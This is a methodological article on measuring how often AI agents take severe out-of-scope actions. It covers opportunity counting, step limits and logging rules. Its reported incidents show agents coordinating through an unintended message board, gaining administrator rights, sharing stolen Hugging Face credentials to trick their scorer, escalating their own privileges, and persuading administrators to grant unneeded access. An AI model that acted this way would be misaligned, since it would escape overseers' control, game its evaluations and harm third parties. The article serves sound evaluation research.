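For capability flow, Xie and colleagues paired a skill that could only search for targets with one that could change them. A run counted as harmful only if the agent changed the target the first skill had found. The agent could do no damage with the search skill alone, so the rate in that condition had to be zero. The 33.6% rate with both skills is more informative because the instructions in those runs did not tell the agent to connect them.

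The evidence for authorisation confusion is weaker. Giving the agent a related task description, without specifying any chain of skills, raised risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. That is more than half of the full rise, so much of the effect may not come from combining skills.

Models' rates of harm also varied by mechanism. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a capability-flow harm under the neutral instructions but installed the harmful item in all 401 trust-transfer runs. A single "multi-step propensity" for that model would average 0% and 100%, so analysts should report a separate rate for each mechanism.

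To show how risk can grow with the number of paths, the paper gives an approximation. If there are N possible paths and each has an average risk r, then

P(harm by at least one path) ≈ 1 − (1 − r)^N

Ten skills allow up to 1,000 chains of three, if skills can repeat. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 for each chain, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. Xie and colleagues caution that the formula does not mean real failures are independent. If all 1,000 chains depended on the same choice by the agent, the true risk could be as low as 0.1%. Counting each episode with at least one path as a single opportunity avoids assuming independence.

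### Three ways for an episode to end

An agent may get many chances to do harm in one episode, but it may also finish its task or give up before taking one. Bouke models this as a competition between three endings. At each step, a running episode can end in approved completion with probability s, safe stopping with probability g, or escape with probability e. Safe stopping means that the agent reports that the task is impossible or hands it to a person. Escape means that an out-of-scope action takes effect, so e is the attempt probability times the boundary yield. Otherwise, the episode continues to the next step, up to a limit of K steps.

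To escape at step t, an agent must first have got through the earlier steps without any ending. Let hₜ = sₜ + gₜ + eₜ be the total chance of ending at step t. The chance of escape within K steps is then

F(K) = Σₜ eₜ × (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs from step 1 to step K. If the probabilities are the same at every step, this simplifies to

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

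The fraction e / h is the share of endings that are escapes, and the term in brackets is the chance that the episode ends within K steps. In Bouke's example, K is 10 and the agent never stops safely. With e = s = 0.01, h is 0.02, and the formula gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or 0.0915, which Bouke prints as 0.092. With e = s = 0.10, h is 0.20, and the formula gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.80¹⁰), or 0.446. Escape and completion are equally likely at every step in both cases, but episodes in the second case end much sooner.

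| Step limit | e = s = 0.01 | e = s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 44.6% |
| 50 | 31.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 50.0% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

Safe stopping can greatly reduce the chance of escape. If the slower agent also had an 8% chance of stopping safely at each step, its chance of escape would fall from 9.1% to 6.5% within 10 steps, and from 50% to 10% with no limit. If the task is impossible, s is zero, and an agent that never stops safely and that nobody else stops will eventually escape if e stays above zero.

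The four-step deletion shows why the probabilities may need to change from step to step. If escape means destroying the live data, e is zero for the first three steps and rises only once the agent has signed in to the live account, because the agent cannot delete anything there before then.

### Why a rate at one step limit does not carry over to another

A step limit can remove an opportunity altogether. An agent limited to three steps cannot complete the four-step deletion, so a harmless record under that limit provides no evidence about whether the agent would complete it with a limit of ten.

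A rate above zero can also be misleading. Suppose a tester finds that an agent escapes in about 9% of runs with a limit of 10 steps. This could be the slower agent in the table, which would escape in 43% of runs with a limit of 100. It could also be an agent that, at each step, has a 45.4% chance of finishing its task and a 4.6% chance of escaping. That agent almost always finishes or escapes within 10 steps, so raising the limit to 100 would leave its rate at about 9%. To tell which agent it is, the tester has to record how each run ended and at which step.

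Runs that reach the step limit need care. In the *SEAM* tests, which had a limit of 40 steps, GPT-6.1-sol at high reasoning effort did harm in only 0.2% of the harmful tasks. But it ran out of steps in 93% of them and finished only 24% of the matching harmless tasks. Its low rate of harm therefore reflects unfinished work more than refusal. At low effort, the same model finished 84% of the harmless tasks and did harm in 3.6% of the harmful ones.

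Statisticians call a run that reaches the step limit "censored", because nobody knows how it would have ended. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) accounts for this when studying how long agents take to claim a reward. It treats an agent that has not claimed by step 20 as having lasted at least 20 steps, and estimates the chance of a claim at each step from the agents that have not yet claimed. In 79 of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke audited, by contrast, running out of steps counts as an ordinary failure or the published results don't separate the two.

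Even complete records may not support a forecast for a new step limit, because an agent that knows its limit may behave differently as it runs out of steps. With two steps left, it might take a shortcut that it would not have considered with fifty left. In 90 of the 102 evaluations, Bouke found no information on whether the agent was told its limit.

### Repeated chances in one episode

Opportunities within an episode share a task, a set of instructions and a model, so severe actions tend to cluster in certain episodes. Treating the opportunities as independent can therefore overstate the probability that an episode contains at least one severe action. Suppose each episode has ten opportunities, with an average risk of 1% per opportunity. If every opportunity has an independent 1% risk, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the risk is instead 10% per opportunity in one episode out of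 ten, perhaps because the task is impossible, and zero in the rest, the probability is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 6.5%.

An agent's earlier actions can also affect its later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model that sees its own past errors becomes more likely to make new ones. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect. That study used simple lookups and sums, which are very different from severe actions, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappeared on the same task when models reasoned before answering.

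Jaipersaud and Creager found a stronger link between one step and the next. They inserted a one-word choice into a model's transcript, either to do harm or to refuse, and then asked the model to act. The model made the harmful tool call about 98% of the time after the harmful choice and about 3% after the refusal. The set-up was artificial, since the model had only two tools and acted immediately after the choice. Still, the result suggests that several steps may sometimes follow from a single decision.

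For the four-step deletion, multiplying 10% by itself four times gives 1 in 10,000, which is correct if each 10% describes agents that have already taken the earlier steps. If a tester had instead measured 10% at the first step and assumed the same for the others, the forecast could be far too low. If agents that opened the folder went on to take each later step 98% of the time, there would be about 94,000 losses in a million episodes instead of 100. The tester has to measure each later step in runs that reached it, with their history intact.

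### Several agents at once

An operator may run many agents on the same task. If N agents act independently and each has a chance F(K) of escape, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − F(K))^N

Ten of the slower agents with a limit of 10 steps each would have a combined chance of 1 − 0.9085¹⁰, or about 62%. One such agent with a limit of 100 steps would have a 43% chance, although the combined limit is the same. The chances differ because the single agent stops for good when it completes the task, while the other nine agents can continue after one of the ten succeeds.

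Agents often aren't independent, because they may share a model, a task and a machine. Bouke shows that the true figure can then be as low as F(K), if all of them escape in the same runs, or as high as N × F(K), capped at 100%. For the ten agents, the range is 9% to 91%. If the agents can also communicate, each one's probability of escaping may change, because one agent may pass on a key that another would never have found, or a warning that makes the others stop.

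Communicating agents can also divide a path between them. For example, one agent could open the folder, a second load the key, a third sign in and a fourth delete the data. If each agent could reach only the tools for its own step, an analyst who tested each agent's episode separately would find no opportunity. In 7 of the 22 incidents Bouke audited, several agents acted together, each time through a channel nobody had intended to provide. The largest was the Hugging Face break-in, in which about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the intrusion. When agents share a channel, the analyst should count the whole group's run as one episode and look for paths across all of their tools.

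## What if the agent created the opportunity itself?

An agent can create opportunities for itself as well as for other agents that share its channel. Suppose a coding agent starts an episode with no path to a company's live database. It tells an administrator that it needs full access to fix a bug, the administrator agrees, and the agent then deletes the data. An analyst who counts only the paths open at the start will record a deletion with no opportunity for it. But if the analyst also counts the new access, the agent has increased the number of opportunities used as the denominator of its own propensity.

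### Given and created opportunities

An opportunity is *given* if it would have existed had the agent done only what its task needed, and *created* if it exists only because the agent did something more. Ordinary work can open up an opportunity, so the comparison is with an agent that does its job. The opportunities that Ying and colleagues introduced partway through a task were given, because any agent that did the approved work would have reached them.

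An analyst can test for this with two scripts like those in the rebuilt incidents. A careful script does the approved work up to step t, and stops if the task turns out to be impossible. A reckless script then takes over and tries to cause the harm. Write Eₜ for the environment as the agent left it at step t, and E′ₜ for the environment as the careful script leaves it. Then

given at step t = opportunity(E′ₜ)

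created at step t = opportunity(Eₜ), but not opportunity(E′ₜ)

The reckless script may use any access that already works, including a key in an unrelated file or a known way around a restriction. It may not ask a person for more access or exploit an undiscovered flaw. Without these limits, the script could create the opportunity itself, and almost every opportunity would count as given.

An agent can create an opportunity by breaking through a restriction or by persuading a person to grant it a new permission. Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to account for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into giving them extra permissions and affordances. An agent can also use something another agent set up, such as a shared store of passwords.

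Searching for access differs from creating it, because any key the agent finds was already there, so the PocketOS opportunity counts as given. But an analyst who learns of keys only from agents' logs will record an opportunity each time an agent finds one. An agent that searches widely will then seem to have had more opportunities than one that kept to its task, even if their machines were identical. Unless an inventory shows what was within reach of both agents, the analyst should list opportunities found through off-task searches with the created ones.

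### Two agents that each cause ten harms

In this invented example, two agents each run for 10,000 episodes and cause 10 severe actions. Each is given 100 opportunities. Agent A takes 10 of them, meaning it carries out the severe action. Agent B takes only 1, but it also persuades people to grant access that its tasks don't need. This creates 90 more opportunities, and B takes 9 of them.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
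|---|---|---|
| Given opportunities | 100 | 100 |
| Given opportunities taken | 10 | 1 |
| Created opportunities | 0 | 90 |
| Created opportunities taken | 0 | 9 |
| Propensity, counting every opportunity reached | 10% | 5.3% |
| Propensity, counting only given opportunities | 10% | 1% |
| Severe actions with no given opportunity | 0 | 9 |

Both agents do the same damage, but B looks about half as dangerous if every opportunity counts, because the 90 it created are included in the denominator. B would look even safer if it created more opportunities and left them unused. If it created 900 and took 9, its propensity would be 1%.

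Counting only given opportunities also makes B look safer, at 1% against 10%, and excludes 9 of its 10 severe actions. The 1% fairly describes how B treats opportunities it comes across in its work, although 1 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. But it leaves out B's habit of creating opportunities itself, which is what makes B dangerous.

### A formula with three parts

To repair this, the analyst has to measure how often the agent creates opportunities as well as how often it takes them. Let G mean that an episode contains a given opportunity, and C that it contains no given opportunity but the agent creates one. These two cases cannot overlap, so

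P(harm) = P(G) × P(harm | G) + P(C) × P(harm | C) + the remaining harm

P(C) is the chance that an episode has no given opportunity, multiplied by the chance that the agent then creates one. Write p for the share of given opportunities that the agent takes, c for the rate at which it creates an opportunity when it has none, and q for the share of created opportunities that it takes. The equation becomes

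P(harm) = P(G) × p + [1 − P(G)] × c × q + the remaining harm

If each opportunity in the example falls in a separate episode, P(G) is 1%. For agent A, p is 10% and c is zero, so the expected rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 10 severe actions in 10,000 episodes. For agent B, p is 1%, c is 90 in 9,900 (0.91%) and q is 10%, so the expected rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0091 × 0.1, which is also 10 in 10,000.

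The two agents have the same total now, but they would respond very differently to a change in their surroundings:

| Change | Severe actions by A | Severe actions by B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Operator removes every given opportunity | 0 | About 9 |
| Given opportunities double to 200 | 20 | About 11 |
| People refuse every request for unneeded access | 10 | 1 |

Clearing stray keys off the machines would stop A but hardly affect B. An analyst who relied on B's overall propensity of 5.3% would expect removing 100 opportunities to prevent about 5 of B's severe actions, but it would prevent only 1.

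The rate c also depends partly on the surroundings. B might gain unneeded access equally often by asking in 1.8% of episodes and getting it half the time, or by asking in 9% and getting it a tenth of the time. Creating an opportunity therefore has its own attempt rate and success rate, and an analyst can estimate both from a log that includes refused requests.

An episode that contains both kinds of opportunity counts under G, so any harm through the opportunity the agent created raises p. If such episodes are common, the analyst should record which opportunity the agent used.

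### Why counting opportunities reached is misleading

In causal inference, this is the problem of conditioning on something the treatment has affected. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, showed that it can bias a comparison. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) gives a simple example. Researchers randomly assign some students to a civics course to see whether it makes them more likely to vote. They then compare only the students who have little interest in politics after the course.

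The students in this group who took the course are those it failed to interest, and they were the least likely to vote anyway. The students in the group who did not take it also include those the course would have interested. The course may therefore seem to reduce voting even if it increased it. Montgomery and colleagues show that such a bias can go in either direction and be of any size. They found the mistake that causes it in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals.

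When an analyst compares two agents, the choice of agent corresponds to the course, and reaching an opportunity corresponds to interest in politics. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop seeking unneeded access on routine tasks:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Created on routine tasks | 100, of which 1 taken | 0 |
| Created on impossible tasks | 100, of which 20 taken | 80, of which 16 taken |
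| Severe actions | 21 | 16 |
| Share of created opportunities taken | 10.5% | 20% |

The training prevented about a quarter of the severe actions, but the share of created opportunities taken almost doubled. On impossible tasks, the model took 20% of the opportunities it created, both before and after training. The average rose only because the model no longer creates opportunities on routine tasks, where it seldom took them. So q can mislead on its own, even in the three-part formula, and a developer who publishes q should also publish c.

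Police records have a similar defect because they cover only the people officers chose to stop, as Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) point out in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. In a blog post about the paper, Knox and colleagues imagine officers who stop white people only for serious violent crimes but stop Black people whatever they are doing. If the officers use force at the same rate in stops of both groups, the records suggest no bias, even though many of the Black people posed no threat. They think the best remedy is to collect data on every encounter, including those in which officers stopped nobody. For agents, this would mean recording what was within reach in every episode, including those in which the agent never looked.

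Another remedy from medical statistics is to group patients by what would have happened to them under each treatment. Frangakis and Rubin proposed these groups, and *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that they work like a characteristic measured before the trial, because the treatment can't change who belongs to them. Opportunities given to the agent are similar, since they would be there whichever model the operator installed. In a medical trial, nobody can observe both results because each patient gets only one treatment, but a tester of agents can run two models in copies of the same environment and check directly that both had the opportunity.

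### How agents made opportunities for one another

In the months before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, agents repeatedly built on what other agents had left behind. OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes but let them install software packages from a shared internal server. OpenAI traces the events back to May 8, when an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not download. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but it accidentally left a file on the server.

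Four days later, another agent that was missing a file wrote a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes began adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The access the agents had for installing packages also let them write to the server, so they did not need to exploit a flaw.

By early July, agents had gained administrator rights on the server and overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared credential from new work, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The next day, agents found a new way to leave notes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research. The investigators found that an agent with an impossible task started the main board and more than 50 others joined within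 a few hours. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked, so that they could trick it.

On July 10, an agent that had reached the internet found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that they worked and posted them on the board, where other agents could get them without searching. Over the next few days, agents shared more credentials and methods. One agent running on GPT-5.6 took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

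The agent that read the ten rows was given its opportunity, because the credential would have been on the board whatever that agent did, but the group as a whole created it, because the credential would not have been there if every agent had kept to its task. An operator forecasting harm should count the opportunity as created, consistent with treating agents that share a channel as one episode. An analyst comparing models also has to record which agent created each opportunity. According to OpenAI, an internal research model drove most of the attack, so a test of GPT-5.6 alone might never have contained the opportunities that GPT-5.6 agents took.

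METR reports that more than 90% of 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack quickly joined in. That figure covers only agents on the board, most of which got there by searching for a way to cheat. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined the attack, so well under 10% of all agents took part.

The rate at which an agent creates opportunities matters more when it shares them with other agents. Suppose agent B from the earlier example posts each of its 90 created opportunities where 20 other agents see it, and each of those agents takes it 2% of the time. That makes 1,800 further opportunities and, if each agent does separate damage, 36 further severe actions. With separate records for each agent, all 36 would count against agents that had created no opportunities, and B's figures would stay the same.

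It is harder to tell whether a group that communicates is more dangerous than the same number of agents working alone. Bouke proposes comparing the two with the same total number of steps, but nobody has done this for the Hugging Face agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. But the investigators say they can't judge how hard the milestones were without more experiments. In the period they studied, the agents never found a general way to trick the scorer.

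### Rebuilding the first step

Wang and colleagues left 35 of 70 agents without their decryption keys to test the decision that started the incident, which was to ask other agents for help on a channel that nobody had assigned. One line of the agents' configuration listed a message board, and no rule forbade using it. All 35 agents without a key read other agents' posts, and 11 of them asked for a key, the first doing so 62 seconds after the first agent started.

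In the matched control, the same line listed a read-only mirror instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it. Half of them had a key and so had no reason to ask for one, so the closest comparison is 11 of 35 against 0 of 35. A result of 0 in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

Agents could reach the board in both versions, so the listing affected only whether they noticed it. The agents tried to create access to their missing keys. The attempt rate was 31%, but the success rate was zero because no agent that held a key ever opened the board. In the real incident, agents found others on the board who were also looking for ways to cheat, so their requests were more likely to get an answer.

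In a separate run with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted requests anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring that the incident report lacks, so the higher rate doesn't show that the rule led more agents to post.

The later escape from the sandbox depended on flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure, which Wang and colleagues could not reproduce offline, so their result covers only the attempt to create an opportunity.

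### Hard cases

If an agent opens a settings file that it needs for a bug fix and finds a live key there, the opportunity is given, because a careful agent would have found the same key. If the agent had no good reason to open the file, the opportunity is still given as long as the key was already there, but the analyst should note the unnecessary step. A sign-in already saved in the browser is also given.

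An agent may also discover privileges while attempting an assigned task. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to give a social media post a particular "updated" time, on a site with no way to set one. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had full administrator rights. It used them to give itself the same rights, then changed the time. The browser had its rights from the start, so anything they made possible was a given opportunity. The agent created its own new rights, but these probably allowed little that the browser's rights didn't already allow.

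An agent's intentions don't affect whether an opportunity counts as created or given. The agent that accidentally left a file on the package server did not plan to start a message board, but the file was there only because the agent had tried to get round the block on internet access. Any opportunity that depended on the file therefore counts as created. OpenAI also found that agents in training sometimes wrote notes on shared systems as a form of memory, and that other agents concluded from the notes that they could collaborate. If keeping notes there was a normal part of the work, a careful agent would have left them too, so an opportunity that arose from them counts as given.

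An agent that has to move a database to a new server must ask for access to the database, so the resulting opportunity is given, but an agent that asks for the same access to correct a spelling mistake on a website creates the opportunity itself. The hardest cases are those in between, where it is unclear what the task needed. For these, an analyst can run several careful agents on the same task and see whether they also ask for access.

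Some cases will remain doubtful, and the analyst should then calculate the figures both ways. For studies that adjust for something the treatment may have affected, Rosenbaum similarly advises checking how the conclusion changes under a range of plausible assumptions. Suppose that 30 of agent B's 90 created opportunities are doubtful, and that B took 3 of them. If those 30 were given, B took 4 of 130 given opportunities, or 3% instead of 1%, and it created opportunities in 0.61% of the episodes without a given one, instead of 0.91%. B would still take given opportunities much less often than A, and 6 of its 10 severe actions would still involve opportunities it created.

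## How can opportunities be labelled consistently in agent logs?

Labellers have to judge doubtful cases, such as whether a task needed the access that an agent asked for. If two people label the same episodes differently, the agent's measured propensity will depend on whose labels are used. Labellers also need ordinary episodes, because public incident catalogues contain almost no episodes in which an agent had an opportunity and did not take it.

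### What incident catalogues leave out

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, up to September 2026. In 184 of them (38%), somebody suffered a real consequence. That share depends mainly on how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
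| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 89% of the attacks and failures, but in under 2% of the disclosures and demonstrations. If researchers published another 100 demonstrations that caused no real harm, the overall share with real harm would fall from 38% to 31% without any agent becoming safer.

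Comparisons within the registry have the same weakness. Among the generative systems that acted, fully autonomous ones did real harm in 54% of records, compared with 8% for assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from disclosures and demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates. It also doesn't show which events contained an opportunity, because the agent's access to tools is unknown for all 487 of them.

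Public incident databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. The number of opportunities therefore has to come from the companies that run the agents.

### How well do readers agree?

Bouke had a second reader answer some of the audit's questions without seeing the first answers. Both readers worked from published reports and papers, not raw logs, but several of the questions would also come up when labelling a log.

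| Question | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did several agents coordinate? | 22 incidents | 86% | 0.74 |
| Did the agent stop safely? | 22 incidents | 77% | 0.62 |
| Could the agent have done the task within its approved scope? | 22 incidents | 55% | 0.33 |
| Does the evaluation record out-of-scope outcomes? | 30 evaluations | 80% | 0.43 |
| Does that record rest on the environment or on a judge? | 30 evaluations | 80% | 0.53 |
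| What counts as one attempt? | 30 evaluations | 50% | 0.39 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the readers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each answer. A kappa of 0 means they did no better than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. For the question about approved scope, the published figures imply a pₑ of about 33%, so kappa is (0.55 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.33. The question about attempts has lower agreement but a higher kappa, because the readers had many possible units to choose from and would rarely have picked the same one by chance. Two questions in the table have 80% agreement but different kappas, because pₑ is about 65% for one and 57% for the other.

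Nearly all the disagreements about approved scope arose because the reports didn't include the information, and one reader inferred an answer while the other wrote "unknown". Readers disagreed about the unit of attempt because papers used turns, tool calls and runs interchangeably. Bouke tightened the rules on the ambiguous points and recoded 50 evaluations from the original papers, making 550 decisions. In 57 of these, the final answer matched neither earlier reading, so two readers can both be wrong.

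Raw agreement is nearly useless when opportunities are rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 episodes and each finds 20 opportunities, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 980 episodes, or 98%, because both answered "no" for 970. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.49, and they agree on just 10 of the 30 episodes that either of them marked. Anyone who publishes an agreement figure for opportunities should therefore also publish these counts.

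### How hospitals and road researchers count chances

WHO's *Hand Hygiene Technical Reference Manual* (2009) defines a hand-hygiene opportunity as a moment during care when hands must be clean to avoid spreading germs. Compliance is the share of opportunities at which staff clean their hands. The manual lists five reasons to clean hands, such as being about to touch a patient or having just touched one. When a nurse goes straight from one patient to another, both reasons apply, but the observer counts one opportunity because one cleaning is enough.

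The compliance rate depends on whether observers count opportunities or reasons. In WHO's illustration, an observer sees nine reasons to clean hands, which make up six opportunities. The worker cleans their hands at three of these, so compliance is 50%. Counting reasons instead would give 67%, because each cleaning covered two reasons, making six of the nine.

WHO also tells observers not to guess when their view is incomplete. An observer who sees a worker approach a patient, but did not see what the worker was doing before, records nothing.

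Jeanes, Coen and colleagues (2018), in *Validity of hand hygiene compliance measurement by observation*, reviewed 71 hospital studies and could not compare their results, partly because the researchers had defined opportunities for hand hygiene differently. Some counted a failure to clean hands after removing gloves as non-compliance, while others did not account for gloves. One study excluded the first patient contact because its observers, waiting outside the room, couldn't see whether the worker had cleaned their hands in the previous room. Only 26 of the 71 studies checked whether observers agreed with each other, and 16 of those did so only during training.

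Automated hand hygiene monitoring can count cleanings more easily than opportunities for cleaning. *Electronic hand hygiene monitoring for the WHO 5-moments method* (Diller, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that counts each use of a soap or sanitiser dispenser and predicts the number of opportunities from patient and staff numbers. A worker who cleans at the wrong moments would raise the score as much as one who cleans at the right ones. *Comparison of hand hygiene opportunities (HHOS)* (McLaws, Hines and colleagues, 2015) still describes finding an accepted denominator, the number of opportunities, as a key challenge for such technology. An operator who logged every deletion but estimated opportunities from the number of agents would have the same problem.

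Researchers who study medication errors use "total opportunities for error" as a denominator. This is the number of doses ordered plus any given without an order, or equivalently the doses given plus those omitted. It includes doses that a nurse should have given but didn't, which a count of doses given would miss.

Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues (2013), in *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, found 23 publications whose stated denominator was "doses observed" and asked their authors what they had used. Five confirmed that they had used doses observed, nine said they had used total opportunities, and nine did not answer. In two of the studies under review, errors outnumbered observations because one dose can involve several errors. *Observational study on medication administration errors at a University Hospital in Brazil* avoids this by counting a dose with several errors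 only once.

The definition of an error also matters. McLeod, Barber and Franklin (2013), in *Methodological variations and their effects on reported medication administration error rates*, found that 16 British studies used three definitions of an error and four denominators. In one study, counting doses given more than 30 minutes early or late as errors raised the error rate for the same 320 intravenous doses from 27% to 69%.

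Road safety researchers have difficulty deciding where one chance of an accident ends and the next begins. A 1982 definition quoted by the Federal Highway Administration describes risk as the probability of an accident in a "trial", which could be a set time spent walking or a set number of street crossings, so someone who crosses ten streets in an hour might have had one trial or ten. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, proposed counting events with limits in time and space that could become accidents and that place demands on a road user's cognition. Elvik's later paper, *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure*, defines the events by what happens on the road, such as road users coming close to each other or one having to act to avoid leaving the roadway. A camera can record these events more easily than demands on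 someone's attention, and according to the paper, vehicle technology should make them countable. For the same reason, people labelling agent logs can identify what an agent could reach more easily than what it understood.

### What to log

Bouke proposes a minimum record with one row for each attempt, including whether the attempt took effect and whether the agent tried to stop. The record has no separate field for access that the agent never used, which an analyst needs to count opportunities. The version below adds an inventory at the start of the episode and some of the details that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep, such as how the agent gained access to a tool.

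| When | Field | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Identity | Episode, task, model, and any agents sharing a channel |
| Start | Reach | Tools, credentials, saved sign-ins and connections, and whether they work |
| Start | Consequences | Which systems are live, and what backups exist |
| Start | Safeguards | Each safeguard by name, and whether it is on |
| Start | Task | Possible within the approved scope, impossible, or unknown |
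| Start | Limits | Steps and time allowed, and whether the agent knows them |
| Each step | Reading | Files and outputs that the agent received |
| Each step | Action | What the agent tried to do, and to which system |
| Each step | Response | Took effect, failed, or blocked, and by which safeguard |
| Each step | New access | What the agent gained, and how |
| Each step | Stopping | Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether that worked |
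| End | Ending | Completion, safe stop, severe action, stopped by a monitor, or out of steps |
| End | Aftermath | Detection and recovery, if there was harm |

The operator should take the inventory from outside the agent's workspace. A file listing every live key on the machine would be dangerous if the agent could open it. The agent could also infer from the file that someone is checking, which may change its behaviour. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports a similar effect in hospital staff, whose hand hygiene compliance in matched comparisons was 78% with open observers and 55% with covert ones.

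An action log can't replace the inventory. Ezell and colleagues note that an agent's browser snapshots may not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session. Snapshots can also miss a saved sign-in. Companies may also delete logs before anyone labels them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and agreed with some customers to keep none. According to Bouke, OpenAI detected its agent's entry into the Australian portal 54 days after it happened. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had a record of that entry to label.

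### A rule for labelling

Before labelling anything, the analyst should write down the harm in question, the threshold of severity, the safeguards to switch off, and the limits on steps and time. The labeller then answers these questions for each episode:

1. Does the record show what the agent could reach? If not, label the episode "unknown" and stop.
2. With the named safeguards off, could a script using only information available to the agent cause the harm within the limits? If so, the episode contains a given opportunity.
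3. Would the same script succeed with the safeguards on?
4. Did the agent create a route to the harm by doing something its task did not need? If there was neither a given nor a created opportunity, label the episode "none", list any attempt or harm separately, and stop.
5. Had the agent read anything that revealed the route?
6. Did the agent take the step that would cause the harm, knowingly or not?
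7. Did the harm occur?

The labeller should answer the first three questions before opening the action log, so that knowing the outcome can't influence the label. Running a script for every episode would be too much work, but one test can cover thousands of episodes if they all start from identical copies of one machine. An episode with five live keys still counts as one opportunity, just as WHO merges several reasons into one. The grade of ease and any inducement go in separate columns.

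The harms listed separately under question 4 are the last term of the original equation, so a long list means the definition has missed a common route to harm.

A second person should label a sample of episodes without seeing the first person's labels. The sample should include many episodes that the first person marked as containing an opportunity and a random selection of the others. In the Agent Incident Registry, a second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly give no agreement figure. Practice beforehand also helps. In *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance*, observers trained in pairs with a target of at least 80% agreement. For agents, about half of the practice episodes should contain an opportunity, because two people who always answer "no" would easily reach that target on ordinary logs.

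When two labellers disagree because a rule's wording is unclear, the analyst should revise the rule and relabel the earlier episodes. If the record lacks the answer, the label should be "unknown". Suppose an operator has 300 episodes with an opportunity, 100 unknown ones, and 6 severe actions, all among the 300. The propensity is 2% if none of the unknown episodes had an opportunity and 1.5% if all of them did, and the operator should publish both. Kumar and colleagues did something similar with 113 records in which the agent's role was debatable. They found that the share with real harm, originally 33%, could be as low as 27% or as high as 42% depending on how those records were reassigned.

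The published results should also use at least two definitions of an opportunity. The answers to question 2 already give the count with safeguards off, and the answers to question 3 give the count with safeguards on.

Sample sizes from other fields may be far too small for studying severe actions by agents. WHO recommends observing 200 opportunities per ward in each observation period, which suits a behaviour that staff perform about half the time. If an agent did no harm in 200 opportunities, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.9%.

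### Six episodes under three definitions

In these invented episodes, the harm is the destruction of a company's live database. The access-only label applies if the agent could read a credential for that database, and it doesn't require checking that the credential works. The would-succeed label applies if some course of action would have destroyed the data with every safeguard as it was. The noticed label applies if the agent read anything suggesting that it could destroy the data. All three labels cover only given opportunities.

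| Episode | Access only | Would succeed | Noticed | Data lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A live key sits in an unrelated file, which the agent never opens. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2. The agent finds a live key in a file it needs and ignores it. A person would have refused any deletion. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3. The agent runs the tests, as its task requires. The test server, whose password the agent can't read, wipes the live data. | No | Yes | No | Yes |
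| 4. The agent finds an expired key and tries to delete the database. The provider rejects the key. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5. The agent finds a live key in a file it needs and ignores it. Nothing would have blocked a deletion. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. The agent has no live access, but persuades an administrator to grant rights it doesn't need, then deletes the data. | No | No | No | Yes |

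Three episodes qualify as opportunities under each of the would-succeed and noticed definitions, but only episode 5 qualifies under both. An analyst who compared only the totals would miss this disagreement.

Only the inventory reveals the opportunity in episode 1. The noticed definition leaves it out because the agent never opened the file.

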